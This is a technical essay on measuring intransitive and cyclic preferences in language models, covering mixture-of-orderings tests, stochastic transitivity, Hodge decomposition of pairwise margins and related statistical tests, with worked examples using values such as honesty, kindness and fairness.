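Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, connect intransitivity with pairs that are hard to tell apart. They had six small models judge the readability of 200 school texts and the quality of 200 student essays, with human ratings for comparison. They showed each model every tested pair in both orders and counted the pair as a tie if the model's choice changed. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 Mini kept its choice for 96% of the pairs that the human ratings placed farthest apart, but only 66% of the closest. The figures for Gemma 3 4B were 46% and 9%.

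None of the six models produced a strict cycle on either set of texts. All the intransitivity involved ties, mostly in triads where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. Between 3.6% and 29.3% of triads had this pattern, depending on the model and the texts. This pattern can be reasonable, since two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. Models with more order-dependent choices also had more intransitive triads, with a correlation of 0.928. Brocai and Becker did not sort the triads by closeness, so the evidence linking intransitivity to close pairs is indirect.

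The absence of cycles depends partly on how ties are treated. Breaking each tie with a coin flip would, on average, make circular a quarter of the triads with two ties and half of the intransitive triads with one tie. At least 0.9% of triads would then be circular for the most consistent model, and at least 7.3% for the least consistent one. Pokharel and colleagues, who asked about each pair in only one order, found rates within that range. The sample was also small. The published percentages are consistent with about 243 triads per model for the school texts and 225 for the essays, and a sample of that size could contain no cycles even if the true rate were slightly above 1%.

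Brocai and Becker report similar findings from two other papers on judging. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) also found intransitivity concentrated among close pairs. They reduced its effect on rankings by comparing every candidate with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced 85% to 90% of transitivity violations to ties.

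Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking. In their data, consistency on the pairs farthest apart correlated at 0.897 with how well a model reproduced the human ranking, compared with only 0.245 for the closest pairs. The argument applies only partly to values, because a model's own values can't be checked against an outside ranking the way its essay judgments can be checked against human ratings. Someone comparing two versions may specifically want to detect a reversal between two closely matched values.

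## Cycles that arise from several consistent orderings

A model can have a real and repeatable majority cycle even if each of its answers follows a consistent ordering, as long as it doesn't always follow the same one. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785. Every voter can have a consistent ranking of three candidates while one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. The same can happen within a single model if each answer follows one of several consistent orderings, picked at random. This account of the model's answers is called a *mixture of orderings*.

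### Condorcet's paradox inside one model

Suppose a model uses three orderings of honesty (H), kindness (K) and fairness (F) equally often:

| Ordering | H over K | K over F | F over H |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-K-F | yes | yes | no |
| K-F-H | no | yes | yes |
| F-H-K | yes | no | yes |

Two of the three orderings support each preference in the circle, so honesty beats kindness, kindness beats fairness, and fairness beats honesty, each with probability 2/3. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) give a human example in *Transitivity of Preferences*. A professor teaches in a different building on each of three days and meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to that day's classroom. Over a term, the professor's choices form this same cycle, although the rule behind them never changes.

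Now suppose the model uses the same three orderings, but with H-K-F for 55% of its answers, K-F-H for 25% and F-H-K for 20%. Honesty beats kindness with probability 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75, and kindness beats fairness with probability 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80. But fairness beats honesty with probability only 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, so there is no longer a cycle.

Each win probability in the circle equals one minus the weight of the single ordering that disagrees with it, so these three orderings produce a cycle exactly when every weight is below one half. If the weight of H-K-F rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the probability that fairness beats honesty falls by only 0.02, but the cycle disappears. The other three possible orderings (H-F-K, F-K-H and K-H-F) shift the majorities toward the opposite cycle, and using all six equally would make every pair an even split.

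### What no mixture can produce

An ordering of three values always agrees with either one or two of the three preferences in a circle. It can't agree with all three, because that would be a cycle, and it can't disagree with all three, because that would be the reverse cycle. The average over any mixture must therefore lie between one and two:

1 ≤ P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2

This is the *triangle inequality*. A cycle with three majorities of 0.70 breaks it, because the majorities add up to 2.1, which is above the limit of 2. Equivalently, the three margins around a cycle must add up to between −1 and +1.

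Pairwise preferences can fail to fit a mixture of orderings even when the majorities contain no cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second professor who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The rates for A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, but a mixture of orderings allows at most 2. To fit one, the professor would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Whether the majorities form a cycle therefore doesn't determine whether a mixture fits.

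In all three versions of the imaginary model, the sum around the cycle is 1.95, so a mixture could have produced any of them. For example, Version 1 could use H-K-F for 45% of its answers, K-F-H and F-H-K for 25% each, and F-K-H for 5%. The triads that include tradition also satisfy the inequality, which is the only condition needed for up to five values. With more values there are further conditions, so preferences among 16 values could satisfy the inequality on every triad and still not fit any mixture.

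Human choices mostly fit a mixture of consistent orderings. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed data from many studies, several of which used options designed to provoke intransitive choices, and found violations of the triangle inequality only about as often as the test's 5% false alarm rate would predict. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) found that every participant's moral choices were consistent with a mixture.

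### Why a good fit proves little

A single noisy ordering also satisfies the triangle inequality. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) restates a 1960 result that if a choice model draws a random utility for each option and picks the higher one, some mixture of orderings gives the same win probabilities. Bradley-Terry is one such model. The inequality can therefore rule out mixtures of orderings, but it can't distinguish several orderings from a single noisy one.

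Random guessing also fits a mixture of consistent orderings, because win probabilities of 0.5 always fit. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) had 20 language models choose between every pair of gambles in sets of five, across 30 combinations of gambles and question format. An average of 25.2 of the 30 combinations fit a mixture at a temperature of 0.2, and 28.1 did at 2.0. They attribute the increase to win probabilities moving toward 0.5, not to more coherent preferences.

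A model that never follows a consistent ordering can still pass a test of whether its win probabilities fit a mixture of such orderings. Suppose that half the time it prefers honesty to kindness, kindness to fairness and fairness to honesty, and half the time it has the reverse preferences. The two cycles cancel out, so every win probability is 0.5, and the test can't detect the cycles because win probabilities don't record which answers occurred together. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, criticized the approach of Regenwetter and colleagues partly for this reason.

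### A direct test on moral violations

A pass proves little, so failures are more informative, and language models fail often. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two situations was morally worse, such as a professor giving a bad grade out of dislike or a boy setting traps for stray cats. Each situation violated one of seven moral principles. The researchers tested six groups of seven situations, with each group in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so there was no sampling error. For each set, they checked whether any weighting of the 5,040 possible orderings could reproduce the 21 win probabilities.

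A mixture fit 13 of the 60 sets (22%), while 36 (60%) had majorities that followed a single ordering. GPT-5.2 did best on the single-ordering test, passing on 10 of its 12 sets, but a mixture fit only five. A mixture fit none of Gemini 2.5 Flash's sets.

The two tests differ in strictness, particularly for a decisive model, so these results don't mean that language models are nearly three times as likely to have one ordering as several. Win probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 have a clear majority order, but they fail the triangle inequality by 0.01. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because human win probabilities are estimated from repeated choices and the tests have to allow for sampling error. Still, the failures are evidence against the idea that a mixture of orderings can explain all of a model's choices on a fixed set of questions.

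Averaging hid most of these failures. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fit a mixture, including Gemini. Averaging can produce a fit from sets that don't fit individually, but sets that all fit will still fit afterward, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. Most studies average over at least the two presentation orders. If a model follows one ordering when honesty comes first and another when it comes second, its averaged choices are a mixture, but only because the study combined the two. Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or which triads were intransitive, in 26 of 30 cases.

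### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, make the most detailed case for mixtures of orderings. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. In the two subjective tasks, the models chose the funnier of two jokes and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice (taken from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on driverless cars). In the two tasks with correct answers, they chose the US city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in four wordings and both orders, and answered each version more than once.

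They first tested for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. They ranked the items by average win probability and, for each triad, measured how far the outer pair's win probability fell below the higher of the two neighboring pairs' probabilities. To see how much shortfall noise alone would produce, they fitted a curve that predicts each win probability from the gap between two items' averages, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The curve approximates any model with one score per item and equal noise, and the approximation works best when scores are close together.

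The observed shortfall exceeded what noise would produce for nearly every model and task. To check whether pooling different wordings and orders had caused this, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and the excess remained in all of them. The median excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.0924 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, where the outer win probability was on average about nine percentage points further below the requirement than noise would explain.

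They then fitted a mixture in which each component k has its own scores, a weight πₖ, and a probability αₖ of answering by coin flip:

P(i beats j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(sᵢₖ − sⱼₖ)))]

The model allows up to five components. Because some may have very little weight, the researchers report an *effective number of components*, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). It is 2 for two components with equal weights, but only about 1.4 if the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The first column below gives the median excess shortfall on the Moral Machine, and the others give the effective number of components:

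| Model | Moral Machine: excess shortfall | Moral Machine | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.078 | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.026 | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.086 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.033 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.092 | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.039 | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
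| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.086 | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

(An asterisk marks fits that the researchers flagged as unreliable because the fitting procedure did not settle properly.)

Adding components never worsens the fit to the same data, so Chawla and colleagues also tested prediction. They withheld all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and repeated this until every pair had been withheld. In most cases the mixture predicted the withheld win probabilities at least as well as a Bradley-Terry model, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and cities. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains to the fits on those two tasks being close to a single component, but nine of those 14 fits had an effective number of components above 1.6. A high component count therefore does not by itself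 show that the extra orderings improve prediction.

The results for cities show that several components do not always mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the component with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and contrast it with the value pluralism they see in the Moral Machine results. The fitted model has the same form in both cases, so the distinction depends on what we already know about the task.

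### One ordering with uneven noise

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering, however noisy, can explain the violations. This goes too far, because strong transitivity only has to hold if the noise is the same for every item. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own mean μ and its own standard deviation σ:

P(x beats y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a standardized difference into a probability. For example, three outcomes could have means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. The first then beats the second with probability 0.9998, the second beats the third with probability 0.57, and the first beats the third with probability 0.63. Strong transitivity requires the last probability to be at least 0.9998, so these preferences violate it by a wide margin, even though they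 follow a single ordering and contain no cycle.

Denver may be a case like this. If a model's estimate of Denver's size is very uncertain, a single score with a large standard deviation could account for much of what the mixture represents with separate components. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with models that have the same noise for every item, so the mixture may predict better partly because it captures differences in noise between items.

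Uneven noise can't produce majority cycles in Mazeika and colleagues' model, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins the majority. It can't violate moderate stochastic transitivity either, because the combined spread √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) for the outer pair is never larger than the sum of the other two spreads. Testing for majority cycles or for failures of moderate transitivity would therefore be a better way to rule out a single ordering. Chawla and colleagues give only one example of a cycle from their 19,600 triads, in which GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

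The option labels could also cause cycles. To avoid favoring "A" or "B", the researchers labeled the options with random letters, but the published procedure draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for all wordings and both orders. If a model favors some letters over others, each pair's win probability shifts in a direction that depends on its letters. Repetition and the controls for wording and order would not remove this shift, but drawing new letters for every question would. Such random shifts shouldn't help a mixture predict withheld pairs, so the prediction results are better evidence for several orderings than the transitivity test is.

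The two kinds of evidence often disagree. Gemma 4 31B violates strong transitivity on the Moral Machine, but its fitted mixture has only one component. GPT-OSS 20B has a smaller excess shortfall on the same task, but almost four components. Across all four tasks, there are eight cases in which a model failed the transitivity test but its fitted mixture had a single component. Something other than a mixture of orderings must be producing the violations in those cases, possibly uneven noise or letter preferences.

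### Where several orderings might come from

Chawla and colleagues suggest that models learn several orderings because millions of people with incompatible values wrote their training text and many annotators with different values supplied the feedback for later training. Disagreement among annotators can produce cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, under a common model of how people's rankings vary, the majority preferences of three or more annotators become almost certain to contain a cycle as the number of responses they rank grows.

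It is less clear that such a cycle would reach the language model. In the usual form of training on human feedback, developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score. As Liu and colleagues point out, a single score can't represent a majority cycle, so this step should remove cycles. If annotators' disagreements do reach the model as separate orderings, they probably do so by another route, such as the training text.

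### Matching orderings between versions

If a model uses several orderings, comparing two versions means checking whether the orderings changed or only their weights. One could fit a mixture to each version using the same items, correlate each old component's scores with each new component's, and choose the pairing with the highest total correlation. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing, and Chawla and colleagues use it to match components between repeated runs of their fitting procedure. One could also fit both versions together, with shared orderings but separate weights. If the joint fit predicts withheld pairs as well as two separate fits do, there is no need to assume that the orderings changed.

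Chawla and colleagues' results show what comparing components could add to a rank correlation. On the Moral Machine, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar overall rankings but some components that disagree, while DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have dissimilar overall rankings but some similar components. The closest comparison to one between versions is Gemma 3 12B with Gemma 4 31B, although they also differ in size. Their overall rankings correlate at only 0.06. Gemma 4's single component favors sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals, and neither of Gemma 3's two main components clearly does the same.

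The main obstacle is that different mixtures can produce the same win probabilities. A model that uses H-K-F and F-K-H equally often splits evenly on every pair, and so does one that uses K-H-F and F-H-K equally often, although they share no orderings. Chawla and colleagues can estimate components only because they assume there are few of them and each follows a Bradley-Terry model. With 50 items, they have 1,225 win probabilities to estimate 254 parameters. Sixteen values would give 120 win probabilities for up to 84 parameters. The imaginary model's four values give only six win probabilities, and even two components would need nine parameters.

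Components are also hard to recover when they resemble one another, as the orderings within one model probably do. In simulations with known answers, the fits became less accurate when there were five components, especially similar ones, and when most answers were coin flips. The components with the least weight lost the most accuracy, so a small component that appears in only one version may be an estimation error. DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 components on the Moral Machine are close to the limit of five, so the real number could be higher, or the extra components could be fitting some other kind of noise.

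If a model keeps to one ordering throughout a conversation, asking it several questions in that conversation might reveal which answers belong to the same ordering. But earlier answers can change later ones. When Song and colleagues showed 12 models a record of their ten most recent choices, the average number of combinations that fit a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7 out of 30. If the record had led the models to settle on one ordering, that average should have risen.

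As with rankings, a poor match between the components of two versions is evidence of change only if the components from two independent sets of answers by the same version match better.

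## Splitting choices into an ordering part and a cyclic part

Mixtures of orderings, uneven noise and letter preferences can all produce win probabilities that no single set of scores reproduces. Telling these causes apart takes a lot of data, but measuring how far a model's choices depart from a set of scores takes much less. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) do this in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* by splitting the margins into a part that one score per value can reproduce and a part that runs in cycles. The idea comes from Hodge theory, an area of mathematics that splits flows, such as water currents, in a similar way, but the calculation needs only averages and squares.

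### Scores, fitted differences and residuals

Write mᵢⱼ for the margin of value i over value j. The method gives each value a score sᵢ and chooses the scores that make the sum of squared errors over all pairs as small as possible:

Σ (mᵢⱼ − (sᵢ − sⱼ))²

Only differences between scores matter, so we can require the scores to add up to zero. The *fitted difference* for a pair is sᵢ − sⱼ, and the *residual* is the margin minus the fitted difference. The fitted differences for all pairs form the *ordering part* of the choices (the gradient component in Hodge theory), and the residuals form the *cyclic part*.

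If every pair got the same number of questions, a value's best-fitting score is its average margin, counting a zero for the value against itself. When a value's residuals add up to more than zero, its score is too low, and raising it would improve the fit. At the best fit, each value's residuals must therefore add up to zero, and the average margin is the score that achieves this.

In Version 1 of the imaginary model, honesty has a margin of +0.40 over kindness, −0.10 over fairness and +0.90 over tradition. Honesty's score is the average of these margins and a zero for honesty against itself, which is 1.20/4 = 0.3. The other scores are 0.2 for kindness, 0.1 for fairness and −0.6 for tradition.

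| Pair | Margin | Fitted difference | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| H over K | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| K over F | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| F over H | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| H over T | +0.90 | +0.90 | 0 |
| K over T | +0.80 | +0.80 | 0 |
| F over T | +0.70 | +0.70 | 0 |

The scores explain tradition's defeats exactly. The remainder is a cycle in which honesty beats kindness, kindness beats fairness, and fairness beats honesty, each by 0.30.

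With complete data, these scores always rank the values in the same order as a Bradley-Terry model does. Version 2 again gets the same scores as Version 1, but its residuals among honesty, kindness and fairness are −0.30 instead of +0.30, so the two versions differ only in the cyclic part.

The two parts are also *orthogonal*, which means that multiplying each fitted difference by its residual and adding the products gives zero. In Version 1, the sum is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.30 = 0. The sum is always zero at the best fit, because each score in it is multiplied by the total of that value's residuals, which is zero.

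Orthogonality matters because it makes the squares add up, as they do for the sides of a right-angled triangle. The *energy* of the choices is the sum of the squared margins over all pairs, which is 2.27 in Version 1. The ordering part has an energy of 2.00 and the cyclic part 3 × 0.30² = 0.27. The *cyclic share* is the energy of the cyclic part divided by the total:

0.27 / 2.27 = 11.9%

Like the coefficient of consistency, this figure depends heavily on which values are on the list, because one value that all the others beat easily can make a set of choices look orderly. If tradition were removed, the cyclic energy would still be 0.27, but the ordering part would shrink to 0.06 and the cyclic share would rise to 81.8%.

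### Curl in triads

The residuals describe pairs, but an inconsistency needs at least three values. The *curl* of a triad is the sum of its margins around the circle:

curl(A, B, C) = m(A, B) + m(B, C) + m(C, A)

Score differences sum to zero around any circle, so the ordering part has no curl, and all of a triad's curl comes from the cyclic part. This curl is the same sum that must lie between −1 and +1 for a mixture of orderings to fit.

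In Version 1, the curl of honesty, kindness and fairness is 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.90. Each of the three triads with tradition has a curl of 0.30 because it contains one of the pairs with a residual of 0.30, although none of these triads is circular. When the data include every pair, the squared curls of all triads add up to n times the cyclic energy. The cyclic energy here is therefore (0.81 + 3 × 0.09)/4 = 0.27, the same figure as before.

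Singh and Davidov describe the cyclic part as a sum of elementary cycles, each of which adds the same amount to the three margins of one triad. The four triads with curl in version 1 are not four separate inconsistencies, because a single cycle of strength 0.30 through honesty, kindness and fairness can account for all of them. Three cycles through tradition could produce the same residuals, because their effects on the tradition pairs would cancel. With 16 values, there are 560 possible elementary cycles but the cyclic part has only 105 independent dimensions, so many combinations of cycles always fit equally well.

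Singh and Davidov look for the description with the fewest cycles. One or two cycles make it easier to see which values are involved than hundreds of curls do. The method assumes that the process behind the data has the simplest structure that fits, which they say is generally impossible to test directly. They construct a six-item case in which two different sets of four cycles tie for the simplest description, though they expect such ties to be rare. For a language model, I would read the cycles as a summary of the residuals, not as mechanisms inside the model.

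### What missing pairs change

If researchers skip some pairs, simple averages no longer give the best scores, because a value compared only with weak ones would score too high. The same least-squares problem corrects for this, provided that a chain of comparisons connects all the values. A computer can solve it as a set of linear equations almost instantly, even for long lists.

The cyclic part can then contain inconsistencies that don't show up in any triad. Suppose a test covers only four pairs, and honesty beats kindness, kindness beats fairness, fairness beats tradition and tradition beats honesty, each by a margin of 0.50. Every value wins once and loses once, so all the scores are zero and all the energy is in the cyclic part. No triad is complete, so there is no curl to calculate. Jiang and colleagues call this remainder the *harmonic part*. Their example is a loop of six items in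 which every complete triad has a curl of zero but the margins around the loop do not cancel.

The harmonic part depends on which questions the researchers asked. In the four-value example, comparing honesty with fairness would divide the loop into two complete triads. Their curls would add up to 2.00 whatever the answer was, so the inconsistency would appear in triads. The harmonic part is always zero if a test covers every pair, and it is probably small or absent in most tests that cover nearly every pair. In Jiang and colleagues' Netflix example, 99% of the possible ratings were missing, but viewers' ratings still allowed a comparison for all but 0.22% of movie pairs.

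They also suggest that curl without a harmonic part roughly means that the order is unreliable among closely ranked items but reliable among items far apart. For example, food critics might disagree about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all preferring the second group to the first. This can't hold in general, because when every pair is tested, the cyclic part is all curl, even if the cycle runs through the values with the highest and lowest scores. To find out whether inconsistencies are limited to closely ranked values, one has to check which triads have large curls.

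Missing pairs can also change the cyclic share even when the model stays the same. If the test of Version 1 had skipped honesty against tradition, the four scores and the cyclic energy would be the same, but the total energy would fall to 1.46 and the cyclic share would rise from 11.9% to 18.5%. With too few pairs, the share is meaningless. Singh and Davidov point out that scores can fit any set of answers exactly if the pairs form a tree, with just enough comparisons to connect the items and no loops. Fifteen such pairs among 16 values would give a cyclic share of zero however inconsistent the model was.

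### A cyclic part without a cycle

The name "cyclic part" is somewhat misleading, because preferences without any cycle can have a large one. Suppose A has a margin of 0.10 over B, B has a margin of 0.90 over C, and A has a margin of 0.10 over C. These preferences are transitive, with A first, B second and C third. But the curl is 0.10 + 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.90. For three values, as Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, show, the cyclic share is the squared curl divided by three times the energy:

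0.90² / (3 × 0.83) = 32.5%

That is almost three times the share for Version 1, which does contain a cycle. The scores are also in the wrong order. B's average margin is 0.27 and A's is only 0.07, even though A beats both B and C, because A wins narrowly and B beats C by a wide margin.

The curl of 0.90 is the same as for honesty, kindness and fairness in Version 1, so curl alone doesn't determine whether there is a cycle. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) give the exact condition in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. If A beats B and B beats C, there is a majority cycle when the curl is greater than the sum of those two margins. Moderate stochastic transitivity fails when the curl is greater than the larger margin, and strong stochastic transitivity fails when it is greater than the smaller one.

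In Version 1, the curl of 0.90 exceeds 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, so there is a cycle. In the transitive example, the same curl is less than 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.00, so there is no cycle, although strong transitivity fails and moderate transitivity only just holds. The same amount of curl can therefore reverse a preference between closely matched values but leave the order unchanged when there is a clear winner.

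A small cyclic share does not rule out a cycle either. If honesty, kindness and fairness beat one another in a circle by only 0.05 and each beats tradition by 0.90, the cyclic share is 0.3%. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the residual a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A small residual means that score differences describe the margins well, but some majorities can still disagree with the ranking.

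Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, studied the same problem in competitive games. Elo assumes that results are *additive*, meaning that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. (The log-odds of a win are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the win probability.) Additive results are always transitive, but transitive results need not be additive. The paper considers three players, the first of whom beats both others with the same probability, while the second beats the third with a different probability. If the first probability is only slightly above 0.5 and the second is close to 1, Elo ranks the second player highest. In the A, B, C example, these probabilities are 0.55 and 0.95.

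Their solution gives each player a second number. The log-odds that i beats j become

vᵢ × vⱼ × (uᵢ − uⱼ)

where u is the player's strength and v, when it is positive for everyone, scales how strongly a gap in strength shows in the results. The example then fits exactly if A has the greatest strength but a very small v, since that makes all of A's results close. Bertrand and colleagues applied a more general form of the model to 4.7 million online chess games. When they kept only pairs of players with more than 80 games against each other, it found a fully transitive structure. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair.

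Language models could have values like A, which narrowly beat everything. Uneven noise has a similar effect. The three outcomes used earlier to illustrate it have a cyclic share of just under a quarter, even though they have a single ordering. So a large cyclic share shows that one score per value is a poor summary, but we still have to check the tournament for a majority cycle.

This also affects a proposal from AI alignment research. *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent* (MichaelA and JustinShovelain, 2020) pictures an agent's preferences as arrows on a map of possible states of the world. It treats curl as inconsistency and suggests removing it with as few changes as possible to get a consistent utility function. Linda Linsefors objected in a comment that an agent may reasonably want to move in a circle or spiral through states of the world, although a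 circular preference between entire histories of the world would be inconsistent.

The A, B, C example suggests a different objection, at least for choices between pairs. Removing the cyclic part would make the model prefer B to A, even though its original preference for A over B didn't contradict any of its other preferences.

### Margins or log-odds

One can apply the same method to log-odds instead of margins. The two scales agree about which value wins each pair, and so about which cycles exist, but they can disagree considerably about the cyclic share. The main reason is that Bradley-Terry scores add up on the log-odds scale and not on the margin scale. Take three values whose scores are equally spaced:

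| Gap between neighbors | Neighbor's win probability | Outer pair's win probability | Cyclic share on margins | Cyclic share on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.9997 | 10.1% | 0% |
| Very large | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | 11.1% | 0% |

With gaps of 2, the neighboring margins are both 0.76. If margins were score differences, the outer margin would be the sum of these, 1.52, but a margin can't exceed 1. The outer margin is 0.96, and the shortfall appears as curl. Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 makes a model more decisive without changing its order, but it also raises the cyclic share when the split is computed on margins.

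The effect grows with the length of the list. Suppose a model follows a perfect ordering of n values and always picks the higher one. Every margin is then +1 or −1, every triad has a curl of +1 or −1, and the cyclic share is

(n − 2) / (3n)

In complete win-or-lose data, values in a perfect order have a cyclic share of 16.7% if there are four of them, 29.2% if there are 16, and close to one third if the list is very long. A circular triad has a curl of +3 or −3, so each one raises the share further. Luo and Liu note that the ordering part's share of the energy falls linearly in such data as the number of circular triads rises. The cyclic share therefore contains the same information as the triad count, but it is not zero when there are no circular triads. Pokharel and colleagues describe the coefficient of consistency as a summary of curl and say that a tournament with a coefficient near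 1 has negligible curl. That is incorrect on this scale, because 16 values in a perfect order have a coefficient of 1 and a cyclic share of 29.2%.

The argument for log-odds is that the cyclic share is zero whenever a Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, so it measures departures from the model that most projects fit. Some work on training language models uses this scale. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a reward model whose log-odds are the sum of a difference between two scores and a cyclic term. They report higher accuracy than a Bradley-Terry reward model on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models judge responses, including a gain of 1.23% with a small Gemma model. They assume, but do not enforce, that the numbers representing the responses average to zero. If the average is not zero, some of the ordering could end up in the cyclic term.

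Log-odds become extreme when a choice rate is close to 0 or 1. If a model picks honesty over tradition 19 times out of 20, the log-odds are 2.94. If it picks honesty all 20 times, they are infinite, and the cyclic share is undefined. A common fix is to add half a win to each side, but the result then depends on how many questions the researchers asked. If the model always picked honesty, the adjusted log-odds would be 3.71 after 20 answers and 5.30 after 100. Even when no pair is unanimous, the most lopsided pairs count for more on log-odds than on margins. In Version 1, honesty against tradition makes up 48% of the total energy on log-odds and 36% on margins.

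Some methods handle extreme win rates better. Bertrand and colleagues replace squared errors with cross-entropy, the measure of error behind the usual Bradley-Terry fit, which allows observed win rates of 0 and 1. However, the energies of the ordering and cyclic parts then no longer sum to the total. Okahara and colleagues estimate the log-odds from the win counts with a Bayesian model that assumes extreme values are unlikely and most of the cyclic part is close to zero. This keeps the estimates finite and produces a range of plausible cyclic shares. With few answers per pair, however, these assumptions may strongly influence the result, and they would affect two versions differently if the versions had different numbers of answers.

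Margins avoid these difficulties. They are defined for every win rate, no pair can contribute more than 1 to the energy, and a change from 19 to 20 wins out of 20 has a modest effect. Since language models often give the same answer every time, margins are the more practical scale for comparing versions. Their main weakness is their limited range. To check how much this matters, we can calculate the cyclic share that a fitted Bradley-Terry model would have on the same scale. For Version 1 it is only about 0.4%, so the limited range explains very little of the observed 11.9%.

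On the log-odds scale, Version 1's cyclic share is lower, at 8.0%, but the conclusion is the same. The share for the transitive A, B, C example barely changes, from 32.5% to 33.0%, so preferences without a cycle can have a cyclic part on either scale. If two versions differ on only one scale, the difference probably has more to do with how decisive they are than with cycles.

### Two tests with opposite null hypotheses

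A cyclic share calculated from a limited sample is never exactly zero, so one needs a test to tell whether it could be noise. Singh and Davidov start from the hypothesis that the true cyclic part is zero, meaning that score differences explain every margin. Their lack-of-fit test multiplies each squared residual by the number of answers for that pair, sums the results and rejects the hypothesis if the total is too large.

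Suppose Version 1's win probabilities came from 20 answers per pair. The total is then 20 × 0.27 = 5.4, and noise alone would produce a total that large up to about 14% of the time. With 100 answers per pair, the total is 27, and the probability is below 1 in 100,000. Counting circular triads, which ignores the sizes of the margins, gave probabilities of 15% with 20 answers per pair and 2% with 100.

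The test still misses some cycles. Singh and Davidov show that in a long list, it has a real chance of detecting cycles only if the average cyclic energy per pair is not too small compared with one divided by the number of items. It would probably miss a few cycles among thousands of items. They developed the theory mainly for graded outcomes with equal noise, such as the point difference in a basketball game, and found persistent cyclic structure among teams in the US National Basketball Association.

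The test can reject too easily when applied to margins from forced choices. For example, a Bradley-Terry model with gaps of 2 contains no cycles, and its scores fit perfectly on log-odds. But it has a cyclic energy of 0.10 on margins, and 100 answers per pair would usually be enough to reject it. To test the Bradley-Terry model itself, one can simulate answers from the fitted model, as for the triad count, and compare their cyclic energy with that of the real answers.

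Luo and Liu's test, SigRank, starts from the opposite hypothesis. It keeps the size of every margin but assumes a fair coin decided which value won. The test statistic is one minus the cyclic share. The test randomly flips the directions of the margins many times and recalculates the statistic each time to see whether the observed value is unusually high. A low p-value means the choices contain more of an ordering than random directions would produce.

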